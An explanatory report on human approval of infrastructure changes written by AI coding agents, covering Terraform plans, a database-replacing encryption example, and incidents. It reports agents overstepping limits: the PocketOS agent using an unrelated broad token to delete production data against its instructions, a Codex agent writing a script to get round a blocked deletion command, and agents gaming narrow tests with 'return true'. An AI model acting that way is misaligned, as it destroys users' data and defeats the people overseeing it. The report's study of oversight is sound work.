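# Human approval of infrastructure changes written by AI agents

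## What an infrastructure plan shows and where a person approves it

With infrastructure as code, teams describe cloud resources, such as servers, networks and databases, in text files, and a tool creates, changes or deletes the resources to match. Teams keep the files in a shared repository so colleagues can read and discuss changes and restore earlier versions of the files. Restoring the text does not always undo a change's effects. For example, if a change deletes a database, restoring the lines that described it creates a new, empty database.

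Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction, now write many infrastructure configuration files. In most organisations a person must approve the change before it takes effect. HashiCorp, which makes the widely used tool Terraform, argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing configuration to verifying and approving it. HashiCorp sells a platform for that approval work, so it has a reason to emphasise this. Whether approvers catch dangerous changes depends first on what they look at, which in Terraform is mostly one document, the infrastructure plan.

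### From files to real resources

Terraform works with the files, the real resources in the cloud account, and a record called the state. The state links each resource name in the files to a real resource. For example, it links `aws_db_instance.orders` to a specific database in a specific account. Without it, Terraform could not determine whether that database already exists or still needs to be created.

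The command `terraform plan` proposes changes without making them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current condition of the real resources to update the state, compares the files with the state, and lists the actions that would make the real resources match the files. This list is the infrastructure plan. A second command, `terraform apply`, carries out the actions. An infrastructure plan is different from a work plan, which is the list of steps an agent writes before it starts work.

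The files describe the desired end result, so nobody writes "delete this server" in them. Terraform works out deletions by comparing the files with the state, so a small edit can remove something large. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the reference for the machine-readable plan, lists the reasons Terraform can attach to a deletion. One is that the files no longer contain a block for the resource. Another is that someone lowered a count. For example, changing `count = 5` to `count = 3` deletes two servers. Changing a key in a list from which Terraform generates resources also deletes whatever was under the old key.

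Renaming a resource is risky. If an agent tidying up a file gives a resource a clearer name without adding a `moved` block to link the old name to the new one, Terraform treats the old resource as removed and the new one as not yet created. Scalr's *How to Review AI-Generated Terraform Code*, a July 2026 checklist from a company that sells Terraform automation, lists this among the recurring faults in agents' work.

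### How a plan marks each action

Each entry in a plan begins with a symbol. Spacelift's *terraform plan*, a guide from another automation vendor, explains the symbols. Each symbol corresponds to one of the action lists that HashiCorp defines for programs.

| Symbol | What apply will do | Action list for programs |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | create a resource | `["create"]` |
| `~` | update a resource in place | `["update"]` |
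| `-` | delete a resource | `["delete"]` |
| `-/+` | delete a resource, then create its replacement | `["delete", "create"]` |
| `+/-` | create the replacement, then delete the old resource | `["create", "delete"]` |

Terraform replaces a resource when a setting cannot be changed on the existing one. The provider, the plug-in that connects Terraform to a particular cloud, reports that the update is impossible, and Terraform plans to delete the resource and create a new one with the new setting. The readable plan shows `# forces replacement` beside the setting responsible. Replacement may be harmless for a web server that holds no data, but it usually isn't for a database. The `+/-` order can shorten the outage, but the new database still starts empty.

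A plan also shows `(known after apply)` in place of values that do not exist yet, such as the network address the cloud will assign to a new machine. The plan is therefore an incomplete forecast. Terraform also lets a team attach conditions to a resource as checks, and HashiCorp notes that some of these have the status "unknown" at planning time because Terraform cannot evaluate them until the apply.

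### A worked example: encryption and cost tags

Suppose a company keeps its customers' orders in a database with unencrypted storage on Amazon RDS, a managed database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer asks a coding agent to turn on encryption and, in the same change, tag every resource with a cost centre so that the finance department can split the bill.

It is an ordinary request, and one that automatic tools actively provoke. AWS's *rds-storage-encrypted*, a compliance rule, reports any unencrypted RDS database as non-compliant, and Datadog's *db instance storage not encrypted*, a rule for scanning Terraform files, gives the same finding high severity. The agent adds six lines:

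```diff
  provider "aws" {
    region = "eu-west-1"
+   default_tags {
+     tags = {
+       cost_centre = "retail"
+     }
+   }
  }

  resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    engine              = "postgres"
    skip_final_snapshot = true
+   storage_encrypted   = true
  }
```

The change removes no lines of text. The `default_tags` block adds the tag to all 41 AWS resources that these files manage, so the plan is several hundred lines long. The first entry below is the one that matters, and nearly all the others in the plan are like the second.

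```text
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address           = "orders.example.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
      ~ tags_all          = {
          + "cost_centre" = "retail"
        }
    }

  # aws_s3_bucket.invoices will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
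      ~ tags_all = {
          + "cost_centre" = "retail"
        }
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 40 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

In the machine-readable plan, the database's entry, cut to the relevant fields, looks like this:

```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
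}
```

The other 40 entries have the action list `["update"]`. HashiCorp chose this format so that a program can scan the list for the word "delete" and catch a plain deletion or either kind of replacement. A script can therefore find the deletion easily, but deciding whether anyone wanted it is harder, because the same three lines would be fine for a test database that someone refills every night.

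AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* supports the claim that one line about encryption can have this effect, stating that a customer can encrypt a database instance only when creating it. The Terraform provider's documentation is less clear. OpenFabr's *Resource*, a copy of an older version of the provider's page on databases, puts the note "Forces new resource" beside the database's `identifier` and several other settings, but not beside the encryption setting.

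The behaviour comes from the provider's code. In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user describes adding the same line to a live database and finding that the plan would destroy it. A reply points to the code where the provider's developers marked the setting `ForceNew`, which means that changing it requires a new resource. An engineer or a model that had read only that documentation page could add the line without realising this.

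The forum user lost nothing because the file also contained `prevent_destroy = true`, a Terraform setting that makes any plan to destroy the resource fail with an error. The example assumes that nobody wrote that line and that deletion protection, a separate AWS setting that blocks deletion, is off. It is off by default, according to the reference for Pulumi, a similar tool with the same database settings.

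The last assumption concerns copies of the data. Terraform by default has AWS take a final snapshot before deleting a database, and the line `skip_final_snapshot = true` turns that off. The setting is not unusual. It appears in the basic example on the provider page that OpenFabr copied and in the forum user's file. Automated backups would not help either, because AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* removes them immediately by default, so the orders are lost unless someone has made a separate copy.

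An approver can learn little of this from the summary line at the bottom of the plan. Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion, so "1 to add, 40 to change, 1 to destroy" could also describe a plan that tags 40 resources, creates a new storage bucket and deletes a disused test server. The machine-readable summary in a log that a user posted in another forum thread, *Terraform plan*, counts additions, changes, imports and removals but not replacements, so the approver still has to find the replacement's entry in the plan.

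### Where a person says yes

A person can give approval at up to four points between the engineer's request and the deletion of the database. Organisations combine these points differently, and few use all four for every change. The person sees quite different information at each one.

The earliest approval point is the permission prompt in a terminal. A coding agent on a developer's machine typically asks before it runs a command that could have consequences, and the developer allows or refuses it. The prompt usually displays the command. If the agent wants to run `terraform plan`, that is mostly enough information to decide. (Planning still carries some risk, because Scalr points out that a file can make Terraform run a local program during the plan, so planning untrusted code amounts to executing it.) If the agent wants to run `terraform apply tfplan`, the developer sees those three words,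 while the plan's 41 entries are further up the screen or in a file.

The next step is review of the pull request, the proposed change to the shared repository. The reviewer sees the difference between the old and new files, usually with the agent's description and the results of automatic checks. In the example, the difference is six added lines that look harmless. Some teams also attach a plan to the pull request. Without one, the reviewer would not see the replacement in this example, because it appears only in the plan. Scalr recommends requiring a plan for every change an agent writes, and stopping if the plan shows a replacement that the description leaves out.

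Approving the plan is a separate decision, although the same person may make it minutes later. In the arrangement HashiCorp recommends for agents, a human-approved merge starts a run on its platform, which computes a plan, checks it against policy rules and waits for someone to approve the apply. This person has the full list of actions and the policy results, but may not know why the change exists or whether the orders database is the live one.

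The last point of approval is confirmation at apply. When someone runs `terraform apply` without naming a saved plan, Terraform computes a new plan, prints it and waits for the operator to approve it. The operator sees the same information as the plan's approver would, but at the end of the job, when the decision to go ahead seems already made. On hosted platforms, a single click often both approves the plan and confirms the apply. Terraform applies a saved plan without waiting for confirmation, so the permission prompt is the only check on an agent that has the right credentials and runs `terraform apply tfplan` in a terminal.

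HashiCorp and Scalr both want to close that route. HashiCorp says the agent may propose a change but must not approve it. Scalr recommends giving the agent credentials that can plan but not apply, and keeping separate identities for the author of a change, the automation that checks it and the human who approves it. Both companies sell products that enforce this separation, but the reasoning holds without them, since withholding a credential is a stronger barrier than a prompt that a tired developer can approve without checking.

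### What an approval covers

An approval covers the plan that the person saw, but Terraform can easily apply a different one. HashiCorp calls an unsaved plan a speculative plan. It describes what would have happened if someone had applied the files when the plan was made. Other changes to the system since then can alter the effect, so HashiCorp tells users to check the final plan again before applying it.

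Suppose a reviewer approves the encryption pull request on Friday, with a speculative plan attached. Over the weekend, an engineer handling an outage opens a firewall port by hand. On Monday someone merges the pull request, and Terraform computes a new plan that also closes the port, because the files do not mention it. The six lines in the pull request have not changed since the reviewer approved them, but the reviewer did not approve closing the port.

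The remedy is to save the plan to a file with the `-out` option and apply that file. According to a HashiCorp tutorial, this ensures that Terraform makes only the expected changes, even when the plan and apply steps run on different machines at different times. Scalr concludes that reviewers should approve a specific saved plan, not the repository branch it came from. People cannot read the saved file directly, so the text the reviewer sees also has to come from that file.

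Even a saved plan can leave things out. The `-refresh=false` option makes planning faster by not checking the real resources, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. The `-target` option restricts the plan to chosen resources and whatever they depend on. An approver who doesn't know which options the agent used can't be sure what the plan covers. Terraform can also call outside systems through "actions", and Scalr notes that a summary that counts only resource changes can miss them.

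### When an approval is a real check

An automatic check is a test, a linter (a program that looks for suspect patterns in files), a security scanner or a policy rule that passes or fails a change without a person. On HashiCorp's platform, failing a mandatory policy rule stops the run, while failing an advisory one produces a warning and lets the run continue. The encryption change would pass many automatic checks. Its syntax is valid, and a scanner that had flagged the database as unencrypted would now pass the file because of the same line that deletes the database. A mandatory rule against deleting databases would stop the change, if someone had written one.

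Review fatigue is the loss of care that comes from reviewing too much, or the same kind of thing too often. Forty identical tag updates in a row cause a little of it, and a growing number of pull requests from agents causes more. Rubber-stamping means approving a change without an examination that could have led to a refusal. Even a diligent reviewer is rubber-stamping the replacement if they read six lines of text carefully but have no plan to read. Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automatic aid instead of checking for oneself, and so missing what the aid misses or accepting what it gets wrong. An example is a reviewer who sees a row of green ticks beside the encryption change and skips the plan.

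An approval leaves the same record whether or not anyone looked at the plan, so the record alone can't distinguish a meaningful check from a formality. A reasonable test is whether the reviewer has the information needed to spot the danger, has time to use it, can refuse, and sometimes does refuse for good reason.

In the example, the reviewer needs to see the database's entry in the plan and know that the database is live and that no final snapshot will exist. Pull request review without a plan doesn't provide enough information, however diligent the reviewer is. The reviewer also needs time to read several hundred lines, or a way to find the relevant ones sooner. The ability to refuse is partly technical, since a button that only records approval after the change has been made can't stop it. It is also partly social, since a junior engineer who is technically able to refuse may not feel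 free to do so if it would hold up a release on a Friday afternoon.

An organisation can judge those first three parts largely from how it has set up the approval step. To judge the fourth, it needs a record of what reviewers did. Five hundred approvals without a refusal might mean that nobody was looking, or that all five hundred plans were sound. Refusals over the wording of a description are also weak evidence. In the encryption case, stronger evidence would be a reviewer sending the change back with a request to keep the tags, remove the encryption line, and encrypt the database by a method AWS provides, such as making a snapshot, encrypting a copy of it and restoring the database from that copy.

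## The case for a person approving every change

The most cautious way to guard against dangerous changes is to have a person approve every change before it takes effect. This is useful even if agents write good Terraform, because an agent can write correct configuration for a change that the company should never make, as in the encryption example.

### Knowledge outside the files

Someone who works on the order system knows, without looking it up, whether the orders database is live and whether anyone has another copy of the data. An agent has to rely on what people have written down and what it can find out by running commands, which may not include the answer.

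In April 2026, an agent deleted a customer's database through the API of Railway, a cloud hosting company. Writing for the company afterwards in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab argued that a person knows "production" (the systems customers use) and "staging" (a copy for trying out changes) mean different things even where an API treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. Railway had a reason to stress the agent's ignorance, since its own API had carried out the deletion immediately. Still, a more capable model would only partly close this gap, because it might ask whether a database is live, but somebody would still have to answer.

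The approver also has to apply what they know about the system. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a near miss described by David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review tools. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but was based on wrong assumptions about the system behind it. The code would have crashed the production database, and a quick review might have let it through.

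The same gap in knowledge is a reason to cover every change, including those that look safe. A rule that sorts changes by risk is applied before anyone with local knowledge sees them. A script can find deletions, but a plan can do harm without deleting anything. If an agent sets `backup_retention_period = 0` on a database, the plan shows an in-place update, marked with the same `~` as a new tag, but applying it turns off automated backups. A team can write a rule for that setting too, once somebody has thought of it. People who want every change approved are counting on a reviewer to notice some of the cases nobody thought of.

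### The price of one missed deletion

Reading a plan costs minutes, and losing a database can cost a company its business. Let *p* be the chance that a change is destructive, *q* the chance that the approver catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of one review. Approval pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Requiring a person to approve every change can be worthwhile even if reviewers miss most of the destructive ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-minute review costs £15 and losing the orders database would cost £300,000. Approval is then worth having if it prevents more than one such loss in every 20,000 changes. If one change in 5,000 would destroy the database, reviewers need to catch more than a quarter of those changes.

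The formula's weak point is that it treats *q*, a reviewer's chance of noticing a bad plan, as fixed, when it may well fall as the number of plans grows. Reviews also delay safe changes and add to review backlogs, and the £15 doesn't include these effects.

An independent backup or an undo period also reduces *L*, the loss from a deletion. If *L* were £3,000, approval would have to prevent more than one loss in every 200 changes. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't do that if only one change in 5,000 were destructive. The argument from irreversible deletions is therefore strongest for companies without these protections.

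### Someone to answer for the result

When a change goes wrong, a company needs a person who can explain why it was made and will stay to repair the damage. An agent can't take on that duty. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Of these practitioners, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten such pull requests.

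Before starting a detailed review, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that an identifiable person would maintain the code, and 32.2% wanted a statement of who owned it. More of them wanted evidence of technical readiness, with 66.5% wanting tests to pass and 56.9% wanting a clear description of the change. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the code.

Many respondents wrote that they had to work out the purpose and context of a change themselves. One wrote, "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does." Others said they now ask the person submitting the code to confirm that they understand it and will look after it.

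These answers support accountability more clearly than they support universal approval. Respondents mostly wanted an owner on the submitting side, and a company could name an owner for every change without having a second person approve it. Their answers also varied sharply with the kind of change. When automatic checks had passed, 73.6% said they would probably accept an AI-written cleanup of low-risk code without further explanation, compared with 86.2% for a human-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 5.4% and 8.4%. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps between human and AI work as upper bounds, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

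The survey covers pull requests in general, not infrastructure plans specifically, and relies on what people say they do. A January 2026 survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code scanner, suggests that practice is looser. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that 96% of those developers did not trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

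Some open-source projects formally require a person to take responsibility for AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

### An author who is not the only approver

Separation of duties is the principle that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive task alone. In a finance department, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it, so a theft requires two people, and the second clerk can catch the first one's typing errors. Auditors of financial and payment-card systems apply the same principle to software and expect someone other than the author to approve a change. Even Meta, which approves some changes automatically, excludes audited code from automatic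 approval.

HashiCorp warns that an agent's own cycle of planning, testing and retrying is not a control, because a confident agent can produce a wrong change that passes all its own checks. The company wants policy rules, human approval and a run history that shows who approved what. But it also says that engineers need not "babysit every run" and that teams can give agents more autonomy over time.

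The principle doesn't specify who counts as the author. Suppose the engineer who asked for encryption also approves the agent's pull request. The engineer is a separate approver if the agent is the author, but has approved their own work if the agent is their tool. HashiCorp recommends giving the agent its own identity, which fits treating it as the author. Amazon employees told the Financial Times in February 2026 that their company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, which fits treating the agent as a tool.

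The second reading is safer. An engineer who asked for encryption expects the plan to be about encryption, and can easily miss that it deletes a database. A colleague without that expectation is more likely to notice. But this reading requires two people for each change, so it takes more staff time than any other form of the policy.

### PocketOS: a deletion with no approval step

Published losses are only a partial test of these arguments. Companies rarely write about plans that a reviewer rejected, so the published cases show how some losses happened but not how often approval prevents them.

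PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. An AI agent deleted the company's production data on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The founder, Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By Crane's account, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's flagship model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single `volumeDelete` command to Railway's API, and the deletion took nine seconds.

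The volume held the production database. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to one project did exist, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get.

The agent could delete the data without anyone's approval. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested, but nothing enforced those instructions.

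A permission prompt alone might not have helped much. It would have shown a web request containing a token and a volume identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, but not whether the volume belonged to staging or production. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is a reconstruction, so this is weak evidence of what happened. A hurried developer could have made the same guess, though a careful one would probably have refused because the task did not call for deleting anything.

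Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a message sent through another channel. Typing the name is more useful because the person has to find out which volume it is.

PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup because the more recent ones seemed to have disappeared with the volume, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Deletions through Railway's API now take 48 hours to become final, as they already did in the dashboard (Railway, 2026). An approval step could have prevented this loss, but so could a token with narrower permissions or the 48-hour delay, during which PocketOS could have undone the deletion.

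### Amazon: a second reviewer, before and after

The December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services is harder to judge, because Amazon disputes much of the press account. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to explore their costs. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but did not in this case.

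Amazon replied that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in this statement that Kiro had deleted an environment.

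The newspaper also reported that another of Amazon's AI tools had caused an earlier AWS outage. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible about approval. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". So the engineer's permissions let the change go ahead without a second person approving it.

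Neither side has published what the engineer saw before the change. A careful colleague would very likely have stopped the change if the proposal plainly said that the agent would delete and recreate a production environment, but this is much less certain if the colleague saw only a command or a file edit, as in the encryption example.

Amazon's remedy supports the case for human approval, even though its explanation doesn't blame AI. Amazon blamed permissions and could have simply narrowed them, but its new safeguards also included mandatory peer review for production access. The commentator behind Last Week in AWS objected that such reviews need the people Amazon had been laying off by the thousands.

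A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned an outage of nearly six hours on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, cited a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) repeated the account. A second Fortune article (2026) relayed the newspaper's finding that an internal document had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting.

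Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Some later accounts, such as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, still present the senior review requirement as fact, but it is better treated as reported and denied. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report, described a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" under which engineers needed two reviews before deploying changes to 335 critical systems. That rule is consistent with Amazon's denial if it covers all changes to those systems, whoever wrote them.

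By Amazon's account, only one of the recent retail incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so having a person in charge of the change did not prevent the mistake. A second approver would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or thought to check. This supports requiring approval from a senior engineer, if seniority brings that knowledge, but not from just anyone.

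### DataTalks.Club: the owner agreed

In the third case, a person was present throughout and went along with the command that did the damage. Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the website of a second project to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he added the new site to the existing Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

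The trouble began because Grigorev had a new laptop and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the whole platform as not yet created. He later recalled in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He saw at once that this was wrong, but he had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so the apply was already running. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

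This moment is the best evidence for human approval in any of the three cases. Grigorev knew that the infrastructure already existed, and the length of the list alerted him. If the agent had waited for his answer before applying the changes, he would almost certainly have refused.

Grigorev then told the agent to clean up by deleting only the new resources, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While the agent deleted duplicates through the AWS command line, Grigorev fetched an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder and replaced the nearly empty state with the real one. From then on, Terraform's record pointed to the live course platform.

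The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state, as a simpler way to finish the job. Grigorev thought this made sense because he believed the state contained only duplicates. The command deleted the database and its automated snapshots, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production infrastructure. The database held two and a half years of students' work, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it about 24 hours later.

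The two accounts differ slightly on whether Grigorev approved the command. In his own article, he writes that he did not stop the agent from running it, while according to the introduction to the Rootly interview, he approved it. Either way, the setup did not require his approval. The permission prompts were off, and in his timeline he blames a Terraform "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's own request for confirmation.

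Turning the prompts back on at this point would probably not have saved the database. A prompt would have shown him `terraform destroy`, which he already thought was a good idea. To see the danger, he needed a list of the resources the command would delete and enough time to read it.

Even then, the list would have needed careful reading. The duplicates came from the same files as the live resources, so both sets had the same names in Terraform. The length would again have been a clue. He had interrupted the first apply and the agent had already removed some of the duplicates, so a reader expecting a handful of leftovers would have had good reason to stop on seeing the whole platform listed, including the database. A careful reader would probably have caught the mistake, but the list would not have shown its cause, the swapped state file, as a change.

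Grigorev first responded by adopting the strictest form of human approval. He decided that agents would no longer run Terraform commands and that he would review every plan and run every destructive action himself. In the same article, he wrote that delegating those commands had "removed the last safety layer". He also set up backups outside Terraform's control, turned on deletion protection, and moved the state to shared storage.

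His emphasis had changed by the time of the Rootly interview. When asked what guardrails he had added, he listed deletion protection, a nightly data export and a separate Terraform project for the new site, but did not mention reading every plan. He said that an agent should have no access to the production database, because a capable agent can find a way around a blocked command. As an example, he cited a post about another coding agent, Codex, which was blocked from running a file-deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing.

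Grigorev has not fully followed that advice. He said separate cloud accounts for development and production would be right for a larger team but too much work for one person, so he kept a single AWS account and relies on the backups if something goes wrong again. He also said he was still overconfident in his Terraform skills, a problem no permission setting would fix.

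## The case for dropping routine human approval

When Grigorev listed his new guardrails in the Rootly interview, he included backups and deletion protection but didn't mention reading every plan. Some engineers and researchers would drop compulsory human review as a general policy. They argue that coding agents have greatly increased the amount there is to review, but people read no faster than before, so compulsory review either creates a backlog or becomes a formality. They would rather put the effort into tests, gradual releases, fast recovery and limits on what an agent can access.

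### StrongDM's factory and the end of code review

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone furthest in dropping human review. In July 2025, its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues started an AI team with a "hands off" charter. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. He adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model usage has room for improvement, so this approach is expensive.

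In place of review, the team wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. It did this because its agents had begun to take shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test without doing the work. The team often kept the scenarios outside the codebase to hide them from the agents. A language model judges how many of the scenario runs would satisfy a user. The team also built working copies of outside services such as Okta, Jira and Slack, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

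McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so his account is evidence that a company can work this way, but not of how well it works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) places OpenAI at the same end of the debate, though OpenAI's position is milder. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used the company's agent Codex to produce about a million lines of code in five months. People may review the team's pull requests but don't have to. If the three engineers who started the project had reviewed all the code, each would have had to read roughly 3,000 lines per working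 day.

Lopopolo has few barriers to merging because, he says, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He also says the approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment in their tools. His product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, so a bad merge did less harm than it would at a bank.

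*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the broadest version of the argument. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, claims that agents can now serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge through a team, at lower cost than people can. He calls requiring humans to review agent-written code a dead end, because reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and the review queue grows with the agents' output. He argues that other agents should review the code instead.

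Monperrus offers no new experiment, and his evidence concerns application code. His conclusion is also narrower than his title, since he keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Whether the orders database is live can easily be one of those unseen requirements.

Bakker (2026), writing as an engineer in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, would likewise merge most changes without further review, and ask colleagues only about specific decisions, if the team trusts its members and has good enough checks before merging and deployment. He holds the developer who opens a pull request responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

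### Applying Terraform plans automatically

For infrastructure, the equivalent is automatic apply, which HashiCorp's platform offers as a setting. When a team turns it on, a merged change goes straight from plan to apply if the plan succeeds and the mandatory policy rules pass. The team then has to write rules for whatever its approvers used to look for.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, went part of the way toward dropping routine human approval. HashiCorp's *Terraform Code Reviews* describes how a developer there who wanted to change some firewall rules had to ask the security team twice for a review. By the time the review came, the branch was out of date and the developer had to ask for another. DoorDash wrote some of its security policies as rules and had a program called conftest check each pull request against them.

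A rule for the encryption example could look like this:

```rego
package main
import rego.v1

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s: plan deletes a database", [rc.address])
}
```

Given the machine-readable plan, conftest would find the word "delete" in the database's entry and fail the change within seconds, even among many tag updates where a tired reader could miss it. But the rule would also block replacing a disposable test database and would miss a change that turns off backups.

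### What DORA found about change approval

The older evidence for this view comes mainly from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, now part of Google Cloud, that surveys people who build and run software. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation sent significant changes for approval to a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. DORA found no link between formal approval and fewer failed changes. It did find support for the opposite effect, in which extra approvals slow the process, teams save changes up into larger releases, and these fail more often.

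These results are about approval by outsiders. DORA advised having a teammate approve each change, backed by automatic checks, which is much closer to approving every change than to StrongDM's rule. The programme's earlier book, *Accelerate*, offers slightly more support for dropping approval. According to Warne's *Book review* (2019), teams with no approval process, or with peer review only, delivered better. That result combines the two kinds of team, so it can't show that dropping peer review helps. Yong's summary of the same comparison adds that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with delivery performance.

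Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey. DORA recruited them through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so they probably came mostly from organisations that already knew DORA's kind of methods. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about their work. For their main application, they also estimated how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure that needed fixing. DORA then grouped respondents by performance and modelled which practices were associated with better results.

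DORA's survey collected all its data at one point in time, so it can't establish whether the approval board or the poor performance came first. DORA observes that organisations often react to failed releases by adding approvals, which would produce the same correlation even if boards did no harm. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, which DORA attributes to tightly connected systems as well as heavy process. The statistical evidence for the link between approval and performance was weaker (p < 0.05) than for most links in the model (p < 0.001).

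A more basic problem is that DORA's results are reasonable evidence about everyday reliability but almost no evidence about rare, permanent losses from destructive changes. The lowest failure rate a respondent could choose was 0 to 15%. A team that loses a database once in 5,000 changes has a failure rate of 0.02% from that cause, so it would give the same answer as a team that never loses one. The measure also counts a lost database and a broken web page as one failure each.

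Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar result from the analyst firm's own research. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability.

DORA has since become more willing to question review. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still recommends peer review but lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake. *Balancing AI tensions*, written for DORA by Baolin and Harvey, says that greater use of AI is associated with faster but less stable delivery. It suggests that organisations ask whether the usual review, in which a colleague comments some time after the code is written, is still the best option. It also suggests that test automation may be a better investment than improving manual review. It draws on 1,110 written comments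 from Google engineers, many of whom complained about verifying AI output, but such comments can't show what happens when a team stops reviewing.

According to Google Cloud's (2025) summary of DORA's 2025 findings, more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. A later DORA report, from May 2026, apparently treats review as necessary again. A podcast summary, DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), lists strong reviews among the things an organisation needs to keep AI from multiplying its problems.

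### Whether approval changes the outcome

The case against routine approval rests on four claims: approval rarely changes what happens, waiting for it slows work, other safeguards catch the same faults, and people can reverse the mistakes that remain. Most of the evidence comes from application code.

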